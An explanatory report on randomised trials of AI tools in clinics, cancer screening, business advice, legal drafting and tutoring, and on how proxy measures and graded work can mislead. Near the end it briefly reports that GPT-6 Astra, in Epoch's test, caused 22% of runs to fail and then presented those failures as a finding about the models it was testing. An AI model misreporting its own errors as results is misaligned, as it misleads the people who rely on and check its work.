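Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%), so the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI. After adjustment, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77). Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but their data show that the two groups had very different mixes of clinics, which may be the reason. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at the Pipeline clinic the numbers were 90 and 585. Penda had split the staff of each clinic evenly for its 2025 rollout, but the trial's statistician randomised officers in blocks.

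If some clinics have more failures than others, perhaps because their patients are sicker, this imbalance can reverse a comparison. Suppose that in two invented clinics the tool prevents a fifth of failures:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A (sicker patients) | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B (healthier patients) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
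| Both clinics | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because officers with the tool saw three quarters of their patients in the clinic where failure is common.

Agweyu and colleagues' model gives each clinic and each officer a separate baseline rate of failure, so it mostly compares officers who work in the same place. The adjusted figure is therefore the better one, but it is still fragile, because 196 failures spread over 103 officers is fewer than two each. In a further analysis, the estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because that kind of model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so a favourable average makes most clinics look favourable.

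The reversal also means that someone who read only one account of the trial could believe that treatment failures had fallen or that they had risen slightly, depending on the account. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in failures that was not statistically significant, while the University of Birmingham gives the raw rates of 2.2% and 2.0%.

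### What the interval leaves possible

The odds of failure with the tool could plausibly be anywhere from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues' best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. A large increase in short-term failures is therefore unlikely, but the tool could have a worthwhile benefit or none.

The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. That is a large effect to expect from software that comments on notes, and the main interval narrowly excludes it. A trial of this size could not reliably detect a real reduction of a quarter, which many clinics would welcome.

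The language model behind AI Consult cost an average of four cents per patient. At the best estimate of five failures prevented per 1,000 patients, that is about $8 per failure prevented. Antibiotic spending was also about $0.15 lower per patient in the AI group (interval $0.04 to $0.25), which is more than the model cost. Agweyu and colleagues made that comparison after the trial and caution that the total cost of owning the tool would also include software, support and training.

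Patients' satisfaction scores tell us little about their health, because few patients can tell whether a diagnosis was right. Scores were the same in both groups, and 95% of patients thought the visit was the right length. Patients could not see the tool's screen and did not know which group they were in. They could judge whether the officer listened and explained, so the scores are decent evidence that the tool did not spoil the visit.

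The trial also checked sentinel conditions, meaning conditions chosen because the right steps are fairly clear. Here the panel's high marks for the notes find little support:

| Step | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Correct antibiotic use in patients with a fever | 42% | 46% |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure in adults | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| Adults classed as at risk of diabetes | 50% | 54% |
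| Diabetes test for those at risk | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Malnutrition diagnosed in young children assessed for it | 38% | 36% |
| Malnourished children referred to a nutritionist | 34% | 29% |

Only the difference in diabetes risk was statistically significant. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool had already identified some of these patients as having diabetes, which would take them out of the at-risk group. The difference could also be due to chance, since it was one of nine such comparisons, with no correction for their number. In seven of the nine, the odds of taking the desired step were slightly lower for officers with the tool. Some groups were small, with only 315 patients who had a fever, but the blood pressure and diabetes comparisons each included more than 5,500 adults.

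### Why better notes may not have meant better outcomes

One possible explanation is that the notes improved but the care did not. The results for the sentinel conditions support this, because prescriptions, tests and referrals are actions as well as records. Officers could also copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so a panel reading the notes may have been rating GPT-4o's suggestions rather than the care. In Prentice's terms, a rating of the notes is a poor substitute for recovery if the tool can change the notes without changing the treatment. But the fall in antibiotic spending suggests that some prescribing did change, and in the 2025 study the raters found fewer wrong medicines as well as fuller histories. The improvement was probably partly in care and partly in documentation, but neither study shows how much of each.

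Failures may also have been too rare for the trial to detect a difference. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial and chief AI officer at PATH, the non-profit organisation that sponsored it, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Alastair Denniston, another co-author, said in the University of Birmingham's account that many patients in primary care have conditions that clear up on their own. A better diagnosis does little for someone who would have recovered anyway. The rarity of failures seems the most convincing reason the trial was inconclusive, but it is not evidence that the tool works. It also implies that even a real improvement in decisions may benefit the average patient at these clinics only a little.

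Two weeks of follow-up is long enough for most infections, and 60% of the patients had a fever or an infection. It may have been too short for illnesses such as high blood pressure, where the benefit of treatment takes years to appear. However, longer follow-up could show a benefit only if officers with the tool had treated such illnesses differently, and they diagnosed high blood pressure and started treatment no more often than their colleagues.

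Officers often did not take the advice in full. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice completely in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought their decision was clinically justified in only 28%. A trial will find a small effect if a treatment is sound but people mostly do not take it.

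The 2025 study shows that uptake can change. Penda's managers coached officers and told each one how often she left a red alert unresolved and how she ranked among her colleagues. The share of visits that ended with a red alert fell to 20% in the AI group, compared with 40% among officers who could not see the alerts. The reduction in treatment errors was 13% after the coaching began, compared with 4% before. These figures also come from the notes. An officer can clear a red alert by treating the patient differently or by rewording the record, and a ranking gives her a reason to do whichever is quicker. The 2026 trial added no such incentives, so it is a better guide to what a clinic would get by only switching the tool on.

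Following the advice more closely would not always help. Agweyu also led *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), in which physicians reviewed 1,469 records from an earlier version of the tool and found harmful recommendations in 115 cases, 67 of which reached the final notes. In 118 cases the tool led the officer to remove a risk from the first draft. In the trial, the panel judged about 4% of the red alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

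The comparison group may also have been unusually good. Penda audits its clinicians regularly, and an older, rule-based system had already helped raise adherence to guidelines from about 40% to over 90%. Officers in the two groups worked side by side and could share what they had learned. The trial also began four days after the 2025 rollout ended, so some officers in the comparison group may have recently spent weeks using the tool. Korom and colleagues report that officers with AI Consult gradually triggered fewer alerts on their first attempt, and interpret this as learning. If that learning lasted, the trial understates the tool's effect on officers who had never seen it.

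GPT-4o, the model tested in the trial, is out of date. In mid-2025, a year before the trial came out, Korom and colleagues already described o3 as OpenAI's most capable model for health. A newer model might give better advice, but it would not by itself make officers follow that advice or make treatment failures more common.

### Mammography and the cancers that appear between screenings

Breast screening has produced firmer results, partly because the task is narrow and researchers followed the women after the images were read. In Sweden, as in most of Europe, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, 105,934 women had either this standard reading or one with AI support. The software sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

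*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports the trial's interim results for the first 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports that the figures for the whole trial were 6.4 and 5.0, a ratio of 1.29 (interval 1.09 to 1.51), and that the number of readings fell by 44%.

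Finding more cancers is a process measure, and not always a good one, because some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. Finding those leads only to unnecessary treatment. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next one. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. Over two years there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers aimed to show that AI was non-inferior, meaning that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher. The top of the confidence interval, 18% higher, is just inside that limit.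 False alarms were equally common in both groups.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes this as a 12% reduction in cancers diagnosed after screening. The data do not establish any reduction. The absolute difference was 0.21 per 1,000 women, and The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the aggressive types (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive only.

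The raw counts raise a question that the percentages hide:

| | AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 |
| Share found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. The other 65 may be cancers that the standard method would have caught at the next screening, in which case AI led to earlier diagnosis, but some may never have caused trouble. Both kinds raise sensitivity, so its rise from 74% to 81% does not show how many of each there were. The next round should help distinguish them, because the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find if AI mostly finds them earlier. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told ecancer that studies of later rounds are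 needed.

MASAI and the Kenyan trial are more alike statistically than their reputations suggest. MASAI had eleven times as many participants, but interval cancers are so rare that it recorded 175, compared with 196 treatment failures at Penda, and the two trials' confidence intervals are about equally wide. If Agweyu and colleagues had set MASAI's 20% limit in advance, their upper bound of 1.08 would have been well within it. MASAI is more useful because the AI also reduced the reading workload by 44%. When quality is at least roughly the same, saving work is a real gain in output, so it is enough to show that patients are no worse off. AI Consult saves no work, so the case for it depends on patients being better off.

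MASAI used one AI system and one type of scanner, with fairly experienced radiologists, and did not measure deaths.

### Colonoscopy and the value of small polyps

In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and removes them. AI software analyses the video and marks possible growths on the screen. Few uses of AI in medicine have had so many trials, but the benefit to patients is still in dispute.

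*Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* (Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues) sets out the European endoscopy society's position, drawing on 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients with AI, compared with 36.7% without. They found advanced growths, which are the most likely to become cancer, in 12.7% of patients with AI and 11.5% without. They also found more harmless polyps with AI, in 34.0% of patients compared with 28.8%.

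None of the trials measured how many patients later developed bowel cancer, so researchers used a simulation of 100,000 people to estimate it:

| Over ten years, per 10,000 patients | With AI | Without AI | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancers | 71 | 82 | 11 fewer (35 fewer to 17 more) |
| Deaths from bowel cancer | 13 | 15 | 2 fewer (10 fewer to 18 more) |
| People needing follow-up colonoscopies | 3,280 | 2,645 | 635 more (582 to 688 more) |

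If the estimates are right, about 58 more people need follow-up for each cancer prevented. The extra follow-up is much more certain than the prevention. A hospital that measured its output by counting colonoscopies would also record the extra follow-up as higher output.

The modelled benefit assumes that the link between adenoma detection and later cancer still holds when doctors use AI, which may not be true. The simulation took this link from an observational study of colonoscopies done by different doctors. Part of the link may come from how careful the doctors are, which the software does not change. This would be an example of the causal variant of Goodhart's law. The benefit will be smaller than the model predicts if the additional growths found with AI are mostly ones that would never have become cancer.

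In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) randomised patients to colonoscopy with or without AI at four Taiwanese hospitals whose doctors already found adenomas at high rates. Among the 1,356 patients analysed, doctors found an adenoma in 58.5% with AI and 53.3% without, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The increase came mainly from growths of 5 millimetres or less. The number of advanced adenomas per patient was almost the same (0.26 with AI and 0.24 without), and more patients in the AI group were told to return in three to five years (10.4% against 7.2%). Less experienced doctors gained most, finding adenomas in 58% of patients with AI and 48% without.

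Pooled analyses consistently find that AI increases the detection of small growths, but its effect on detecting advanced adenomas, which matter more, is less clear. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (2026), which combines 48 trials, finds that three widely used systems raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 15% to 26%. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) cites another analysis of 48 trials in which no system significantly improved the detection of advanced adenomas.

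In 2025 three expert panels drew different conclusions about computer-aided polyp detection from essentially the same evidence. The BMJ's *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* advises against routine use, while the European society advises in favour of the technology, after a vote of 13 to 6. Both call their recommendations weak. The American Gastroenterological Association makes no recommendation in *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*, citing very low certainty about the effect on cancer and deaths. According to The Hospitalist (2025), the American and BMJ panels collaborated on the evidence review. The European panel also used the BMJ's evidence.

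The disagreement is therefore mostly about values. The BMJ panel gave more weight to avoiding the near-certain burden of extra colonoscopies and anxiety, while the European majority gave more weight to a small and uncertain chance of avoiding cancer. Trials that followed patients long enough to measure cancer rates might resolve this, but more trials of detection rates would not, because the panels already accept that AI finds more adenomas. In March 2026 NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026) allowed the English health service to use six of these systems while researchers gather evidence. NICE lists one ongoing study of cancer rates after AI-supported detection.

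### More patients per bed

Some randomised trials measure efficiency and patients' experience instead of health. OrthoPilot is an AI system that retrieves scans, test results and medical literature and recommends care for people with bone, joint and muscle problems, from admission to rehabilitation. *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-month randomised deployment of the system with 8,240 inpatients at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai. The hospital treated 9.7% more cases per bed with the system. Doctors and nurses had less work, and patients reported better communication and easier access to information about their health.

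The randomised design gives confidence that the system caused the increase in cases per bed, but cases per bed measures throughput, not quality. Patients may have gone home sooner because staff planned their operations and discharge better, or they may have gone home too soon. Readmissions and complications could help to distinguish these explanations within weeks. It takes longer to learn whether patients regained the use of a knee or a shoulder, and Li and colleagues note that recovery from such conditions takes months or years.

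In a separate study of 1,870 complex patients, doctors using OrthoPilot got every step of management right in 27.2% of cases, against 16.6% without it. That is a large improvement in process, measured in live clinical work. AI Consult also improved the ratings of diagnoses and plans by a wide margin, so the OrthoPilot result is a good reason to follow its patients until they have recovered, but it cannot replace that follow-up.

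## Experiments on AI in advice, legal work and tutoring

Researchers can measure the client's own result sooner in advice, legal work and tutoring than in most of medicine, because a shopkeeper knows her takings every week, a tribunal records who won, and a pupil gets an exam mark. Some researchers have done so. Others graded documents written with AI's help or asked staff whether the tool was useful, but neither measure shows how the client fared.

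### Business advice in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) measured how advice from an AI affected the revenue and profit of small businesses in Kenya. From May 2023, the researchers recruited 640 owners of businesses such as fast-food joints and poultry farms. They gave a randomly chosen group free access on WhatsApp to a GPT-4 assistant that answered each question with three to five practical suggestions, and gave the rest business training guides. They surveyed both groups four times over two months and combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit into one index.

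On average, the assistant made no detectable difference. The main estimate in the 2024 draft was a gain of 0.05 standard deviations (interval −0.06 to 0.16). But the effect differed between owners who started above and below the median, a comparison the researchers had planned in advance. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the assistant made the weaker businesses do nearly 10% worse and may have made the stronger ones do more than 15% better.

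Weaker and stronger business owners asked similar questions and got similar advice. The average owner received nearly two dozen suggestions, and the two groups differed in which ones they acted on. Otis and colleagues found that weaker owners were especially likely to cut prices and spend more on advertising, which can easily lose money. Stronger owners picked suggestions that suited their business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash. Experts rating the assistant's answers would probably have given both groups the same score, and so would have missed the harm to weaker owners and the benefit to stronger ones.

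This explanation comes from an exploratory reading of messages and survey answers, so it is less certain than the difference in performance. The owners also reported their own profits, and those given a free tool may have overstated them to please the researchers, who gave the comparison group guides to try to limit this. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one might give fewer generic suggestions, though owners would still have to choose among them.

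An advice service that copied this method would have to decide how to combine its clients' results. Suppose one client earns 10,000 shillings a month and loses 10% by taking the advice, while another earns 40,000 and gains 15%. Their joint income rises by 5,000 shillings, or 10%, although the client who earned less is worse off. A charity that helps struggling businesses would call that a failure, but a bank lending to both clients might not.

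### The public asking chatbots about symptoms

Choosing badly among suggestions also led to poor results in a study of medical advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what they would do if they had them at home (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). Participants chose among five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

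The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots or to a comparison group that could use its usual methods, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models. They collected the data from August to October 2024, and all three models are now old.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
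| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

People using the chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The comparison group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (interval 1.45 to 2.13). All the groups were about equally likely to choose the right action, and most participants chose a wrong one.

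Participants often left out symptoms, including in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, so the chatbot had less information than when it was given the whole scenario. Participants also failed to pick out the right answer when the chatbot gave it. The chatbots suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed 1.3, of which 39% were correct, so their choices were little better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

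Command R+ did worst of the three models at naming conditions on its own and best in conversation with participants. The conversation scores have margins of error of about six points either way, so their order may be due to chance. Still, a clinic that chose its chatbot only by the model's own score would have learned little about how patients would do with it. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, but their scores on the different scenarios were unrelated to those of real people, so this kind of simulation would be a cheap but misleading test.

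The study measured people's decisions about invented illnesses, not their health. Someone with a real, frightening headache might describe it more fully, or might panic. Newer models may ask better questions, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models will help real users or only widen the gap between how well the model does alone and how well people do with it.

Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a randomised trial and a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles of a chatbot for caseworkers who advise people on public benefits such as Medicaid. The chatbot raised the caseworkers' accuracy by 40% on average, and most in the hardest cases, but use tended to decline over time. Accuracy here is a process measure, so it does not show whether families received more of the money due to them. Benefit offices hold the records that could show this.

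### Legal drafting: speed and graded quality

In the best-known experiments in law, researchers grade documents that students write for invented clients. Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota has worked on three of these experiments, each using a newer model than the last.

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023 in which law students did four tasks, such as drafting a complaint and a client memo, with or without GPT-4. The graders did not know who had used it. Fifty-nine students finished, and 22 others dropped out and were replaced. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 127 students and six tasks. It compared work done without AI, with o1-preview (an early OpenAI model that reasons before it answers) and with Vincent AI (a legal tool that looks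 up sources and bases its answers on them).

The third trial, summarised in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, took place in autumn 2025 with about 100 students and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Half used AI to work out the legal rules from a set of materials, and half did this unaided.

| Trial and AI | Time | Graded quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, GPT-4 | 12% to 32% less | Slight and inconsistent gains |
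| Second trial, o1-preview | 12% to 28% less on five of six tasks | 10% to 28% better on four of six |
| Second trial, Vincent AI | 14% to 37% less on five of six tasks | 8% to 15% better on four of six |
| 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, working out the rules | Less | 50% to 70% better |

The time savings in the first row come from Legal Futures' *AI helps lawyers complete work quicker, study finds*. The figures for the second trial come from LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025), which reported on the draft.

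In 2023, GPT-4 saved time but did little for quality. Later trials found real gains in both, so the GPT-4 result is a poor guide to present tools. The rows of the table don't show a clear trend, however, because the tasks differ and a percentage gain in a grade depends on where the marking scale starts. A memo that rises from 2 to 3 on a scale of 0 to 4 is 50% better, but the same improvement on a scale of 1 to 5, from 3 to 4, is 33%.

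The second trial also combined speed and quality into one productivity figure. The published version reports significant gains of 50% to 130% on five of the six tasks, which is more than the average grades and times suggest. If productivity means marks per hour, combining Vincent AI's best quality gain (15%) with its best time saving (37%) gives an increase of only about 83% (1.15 / 0.63). The researchers may have averaged each student's marks per hour, which gives a lot of weight to the few who finish very quickly. A law firm would do better to assess speed and quality separately, since saving time doesn't make up for losing a client's case.

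According to LawNext, the gains in the second trial were mainly in clarity, organisation and professionalism. Clients can judge clarity far more easily than accuracy, and evidence that either tool improved accuracy was mixed. The exception was that o1-preview improved accuracy when the task concerned a single document supplied with the assignment. o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three of the six tasks, but it produced more invented material than Vincent AI.

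### Taking the AI away, and giving it back

Schwarcz and his colleagues designed the 2025 trial to find out whether lawyers who let AI digest the law understand it less well. After the first stage, all the students answered questions and applied the rules to a new situation without AI. Students who had used AI earlier did better on these tasks, although Schwarcz says in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better* that the team had registered a prediction that they would do worse.

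The advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for how well each student had worked out the rules in the first stage. Schwarcz concludes that AI gave students a better grasp of the law, which they kept for the second stage. By Ross Prentice's test for substitute measures, the first grade seems to capture the AI's whole effect on the second. That would make it a good proxy, at least for a task done within the same three hours, although about 100 students are too few to rule out some remaining effect.

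The students also had instructions to read the sources, check the AI's summary against them and ask follow-up questions, so a firm that provides the same software without those instructions is not repeating the experiment.

In the last stage, everyone used AI to revise their memos. Weaker drafts often improved, and stronger ones sometimes got worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with about 20 minutes left let the AI make their precise wording vaguer, but calls this speculation. The pattern could also be the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, since the best drafts probably scored well partly by luck. Nobody revised without AI, so the trial cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

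### A pilot in legal aid

In *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, Chien and Kim (2025) gave 91 people in working law offices one or two months of paid AI tools, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3 and two legal products (Law360, *Gen AI Shows Promise — And Peril — For Pro Se Litigants*). Afterwards, 90% of the participants said they were more productive, but only a quarter put the increase at medium or high, according to Law360's *Study Sees Promise For Gen AI Tools In Closing Justice Gap*.

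Legal Services Corporation's *Results from the First Field Study of AI for Legal Aid* describes a trial in which all the participants had AI tools and a randomly chosen group also got "concierge" support, meaning office hours, help and examples from colleagues. It reports significantly better outcomes for the group with this support, but those outcomes were how much the staff used the tools and what they thought of them. The trial is useful evidence on how to introduce AI to an office, but it did not measure whether clients won more often or, for example, kept their homes.

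### Following legal cases to their result

Research that predates today's AI shows that outcomes for legal clients can be measured. *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (Greiner and Pattanayak, 2012) studied 207 people in Massachusetts contesting decisions about unemployment benefits. The Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, a well-regarded student-run law clinic, had more applicants than it could help and randomly chose which ones to offer a lawyer. The researchers looked up each result in official records.

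The offer had no statistically significant effect on whether people won, but it delayed their cases by about two weeks. Roughly a third of the clinic's clients had been wrongly refused benefits and would eventually win, so for them the delay probably meant waiting longer for money they needed. Greiner and Pattanayak concluded that, in purely financial terms, these clients might have been better off without the offer.

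*Iatrogenic Legal Assistance* (Balkinization, 2011), a comment on an earlier draft, said the offers had ended up hurting claimants. That claim is stronger than the data support. The trial could not rule out a modest increase in the chance of winning, and it recorded when judges decided cases, not when people were paid. It also measured only money and time, although a client may value having someone on her side at a frightening hearing.

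The result also depends heavily on what people did when they got no offer. Some found a lawyer elsewhere, and some who got the offer did not take it up. The trial therefore compared two groups that both contained people with lawyers. If an offer matters only because it leads people to use a lawyer, and all the lawyers are equally good, then

effect of the offer = (share using a lawyer with the offer − share using one without it) × effect of having a lawyer

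Suppose a lawyer raises a claimant's chance of winning from 60% to 80%, and 90% of people offered a lawyer use one. The table shows how the measured difference in win rates shrinks as more people without an offer find their own lawyers. The last column gives the number of people each group needs for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| People without the offer who find a lawyer | Win with the offer | Win without it | Difference | People needed per group |
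|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 60% | 18 points | about 100 |
| Half | 78% | 70% | 8 points | about 470 |
| Four in five | 78% | 76% | 2 points | about 6,900 |

The lawyers are equally good in every row. A trial of 207 people would usually detect their effect in the first row, probably miss it in the second and almost certainly miss it in the third. Researchers can estimate the effect of having a lawyer by dividing the effect of the offer by the difference in use, but the estimate becomes very uncertain when that difference is small. Greiner and Pattanayak could not reach a firm conclusion about whether having a lawyer helped people to win.

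Even people who went to their hearing alone may not have needed much help. Greiner and Pattanayak suggest that the clinic's way of finding clients may have attracted unusually capable and motivated people, that the judges may have been good at helping people without lawyers, or that the issues may have been simple. In each case an excellent lawyer would change little. A trial of outcomes measures service quality, meaning the difference the service makes to the client, and they stress that it does not measure how good the lawyering is.

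They also reviewed dozens of earlier studies that compared represented and unrepresented clients without randomising, and judged almost all of them untrustworthy. Lawyers choose promising cases, and determined clients look for lawyers, so represented people might win more often even if their lawyers did nothing. An office that compares its AI-assisted cases with the rest will have the same problem if staff decide which cases go to the AI.

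In *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance*, Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2013) report a randomized trial with tenants facing eviction. All the tenants got at least limited help, and some were randomly offered a lawyer to handle the whole case. Such a trial shows what full representation adds to limited help, which a legal aid office with a fixed budget needs to know when choosing between them.

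Researchers who test AI advice have to define the comparison just as carefully, because clients in the group without it may use a chatbot on their own phones. In the Kenyan trial, the comparison group had guides that almost nobody used, and only one of the 640 owners mentioned them as a reason for changing anything, so the assistant was in effect compared with nothing. Bean's chatbots were compared with internet search and common sense, and they did worse. If more of the comparison group now gets AI advice elsewhere, a trial today would find a smaller effect from the same assistant than a trial in 2023, even though the assistant was no worse.

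### Tutoring

Tutoring is meant to help students do the work alone, so an exam without help comes close to measuring its result. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that used such an exam. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey practised mathematics in one of three ways. One group used GPT Base, an ordinary GPT-4 chat window. Another used GPT Tutor, the same model with input from teachers and instructions to give hints instead of answers. The third had only textbooks and other traditional materials.

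| | Practice score, compared with no AI | Later exam without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

The practice scores and the fall in the exam score for GPT Base come from *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the exam scores of students who had used GPT Tutor did not differ significantly from those of students who had not used AI.

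Bastani and colleagues think that students used GPT Base as a "crutch", getting through the exercises without learning from them. The redesigned version, GPT Tutor, largely removed the harm. It also raised practice scores by far more than GPT Base did, but produced no measurable gain in the exam. A school that judged the software by practice scores would have considered both versions successful and GPT Tutor much the better of the two. Practice scores used to be a fair sign of learning because students had to do the thinking to earn them.

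Later trials do not all agree. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an analytical essay on it in supervised sessions, with or without ordinary generative AI. They then took tests without it. Students who had used AI wrote essays of about the same quality as the others but scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on the tests, and the gain was still there a week later.

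Bloomberg Law's *University of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss* (2026) quotes Stanford law professor Julian Nyarko calling the evidence on lost skills "complicated". Nyarko mentions a Cornell University study in which students who used AI on a first task did worse on the next ones and gave up sooner. He contrasts it with the Minnesota trial, which he says found no harm. Students in that trial in fact did better afterwards.

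*Verified, not generated* (2026) offers one explanation of such conflicts. It reviews trials where AI narrowed the gap between strong and weak users and trials where it widened the gap or did harm. AI helped weaker users when it supplied expertise they lacked or did a task it was reliably good at. In one case, inexperienced sales agents gained nearly six times as much as experienced ones. Where AI did harm, as with the Kenyan owners and the Turkish students, users had to decide what to accept and how far to rely on AI.

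That account fits the Kenyan owners well, but it fits Contractor and Reyes's students less well, because they learned more even with an ordinary chatbot that had no safeguards. The nature of the first task may matter as much as who decides. A student who lets AI solve a practice equation skips the only useful part of the exercise, but one who lets it explain an unfamiliar topic, or the rules in a pile of cases, still has the explanation to read and may understand it better than one she pieced together herself. This is a guess, because no single trial has compared the two kinds of task with the same students and the same model.

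An exam without AI is a fair test of tutoring, but not of every service. A client who needs a contract doesn't benefit from her lawyer being able to draft it unaided. The test does matter for a law firm that trains its own juniors, because they will later have to judge whether the AI's drafts are right. Schwarcz considers the long-term effect on their skills the biggest risk, and says his trial cannot measure it.

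## Grading the work itself, by experts and by machines

Few organisations can run a randomised trial, and many cannot wait a year to learn what happened to their clients, but most can ask experts to grade finished work. Researchers did this with the clinic notes in Kenya and the law students' memos in Minnesota. In a blinded review, the experts do not know who or what produced each piece of work.

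### How a blinded review works

Suppose a debt advice line wants to know whether its letters to creditors have improved since some advisers began drafting them with AI. It takes a random sample of letters from all its closed cases, because staff would tend to pick letters they are proud of. Someone who won't be grading the letters then removes names, dates and traces of the software, and shuffles the AI-drafted letters in with the rest.

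The graders mark each letter against a written scoring guide. They might check whether the letter gives the right sum, relies on a rule that applies to this debt, and requests something the creditor can grant. Yes-or-no items like these make the score depend less on a general impression.

The guide also needs a rule for combining the items, and the choice of rule can change the result completely. GDP.pdf, which tests how well AI models answer questions about long professional documents, has 1,275 criteria written by experts and gives credit for a task only if the answer meets every criterion that applies. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 33.2% of tasks. It may still have met most of the criteria, since a model that met each of 13 criteria 92% of the time, independently, would pass only about a third of its tasks (0.92¹³ ≈ 0.34).

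Averaging the items has the opposite fault, because a good average can hide a mistake that makes the work unusable. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave six AI models 11 of its own tasks and marked the results by the standards it applies to employees (the test is also described in Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models met 65% of the items on average, yet Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work they produced if it had come from an employee. In one, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in an experiment, so that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the employee standard.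 The advice line should choose its rule by how much harm a single mistake does, since a letter that gives the wrong sum is useless even if everything else in it is right.

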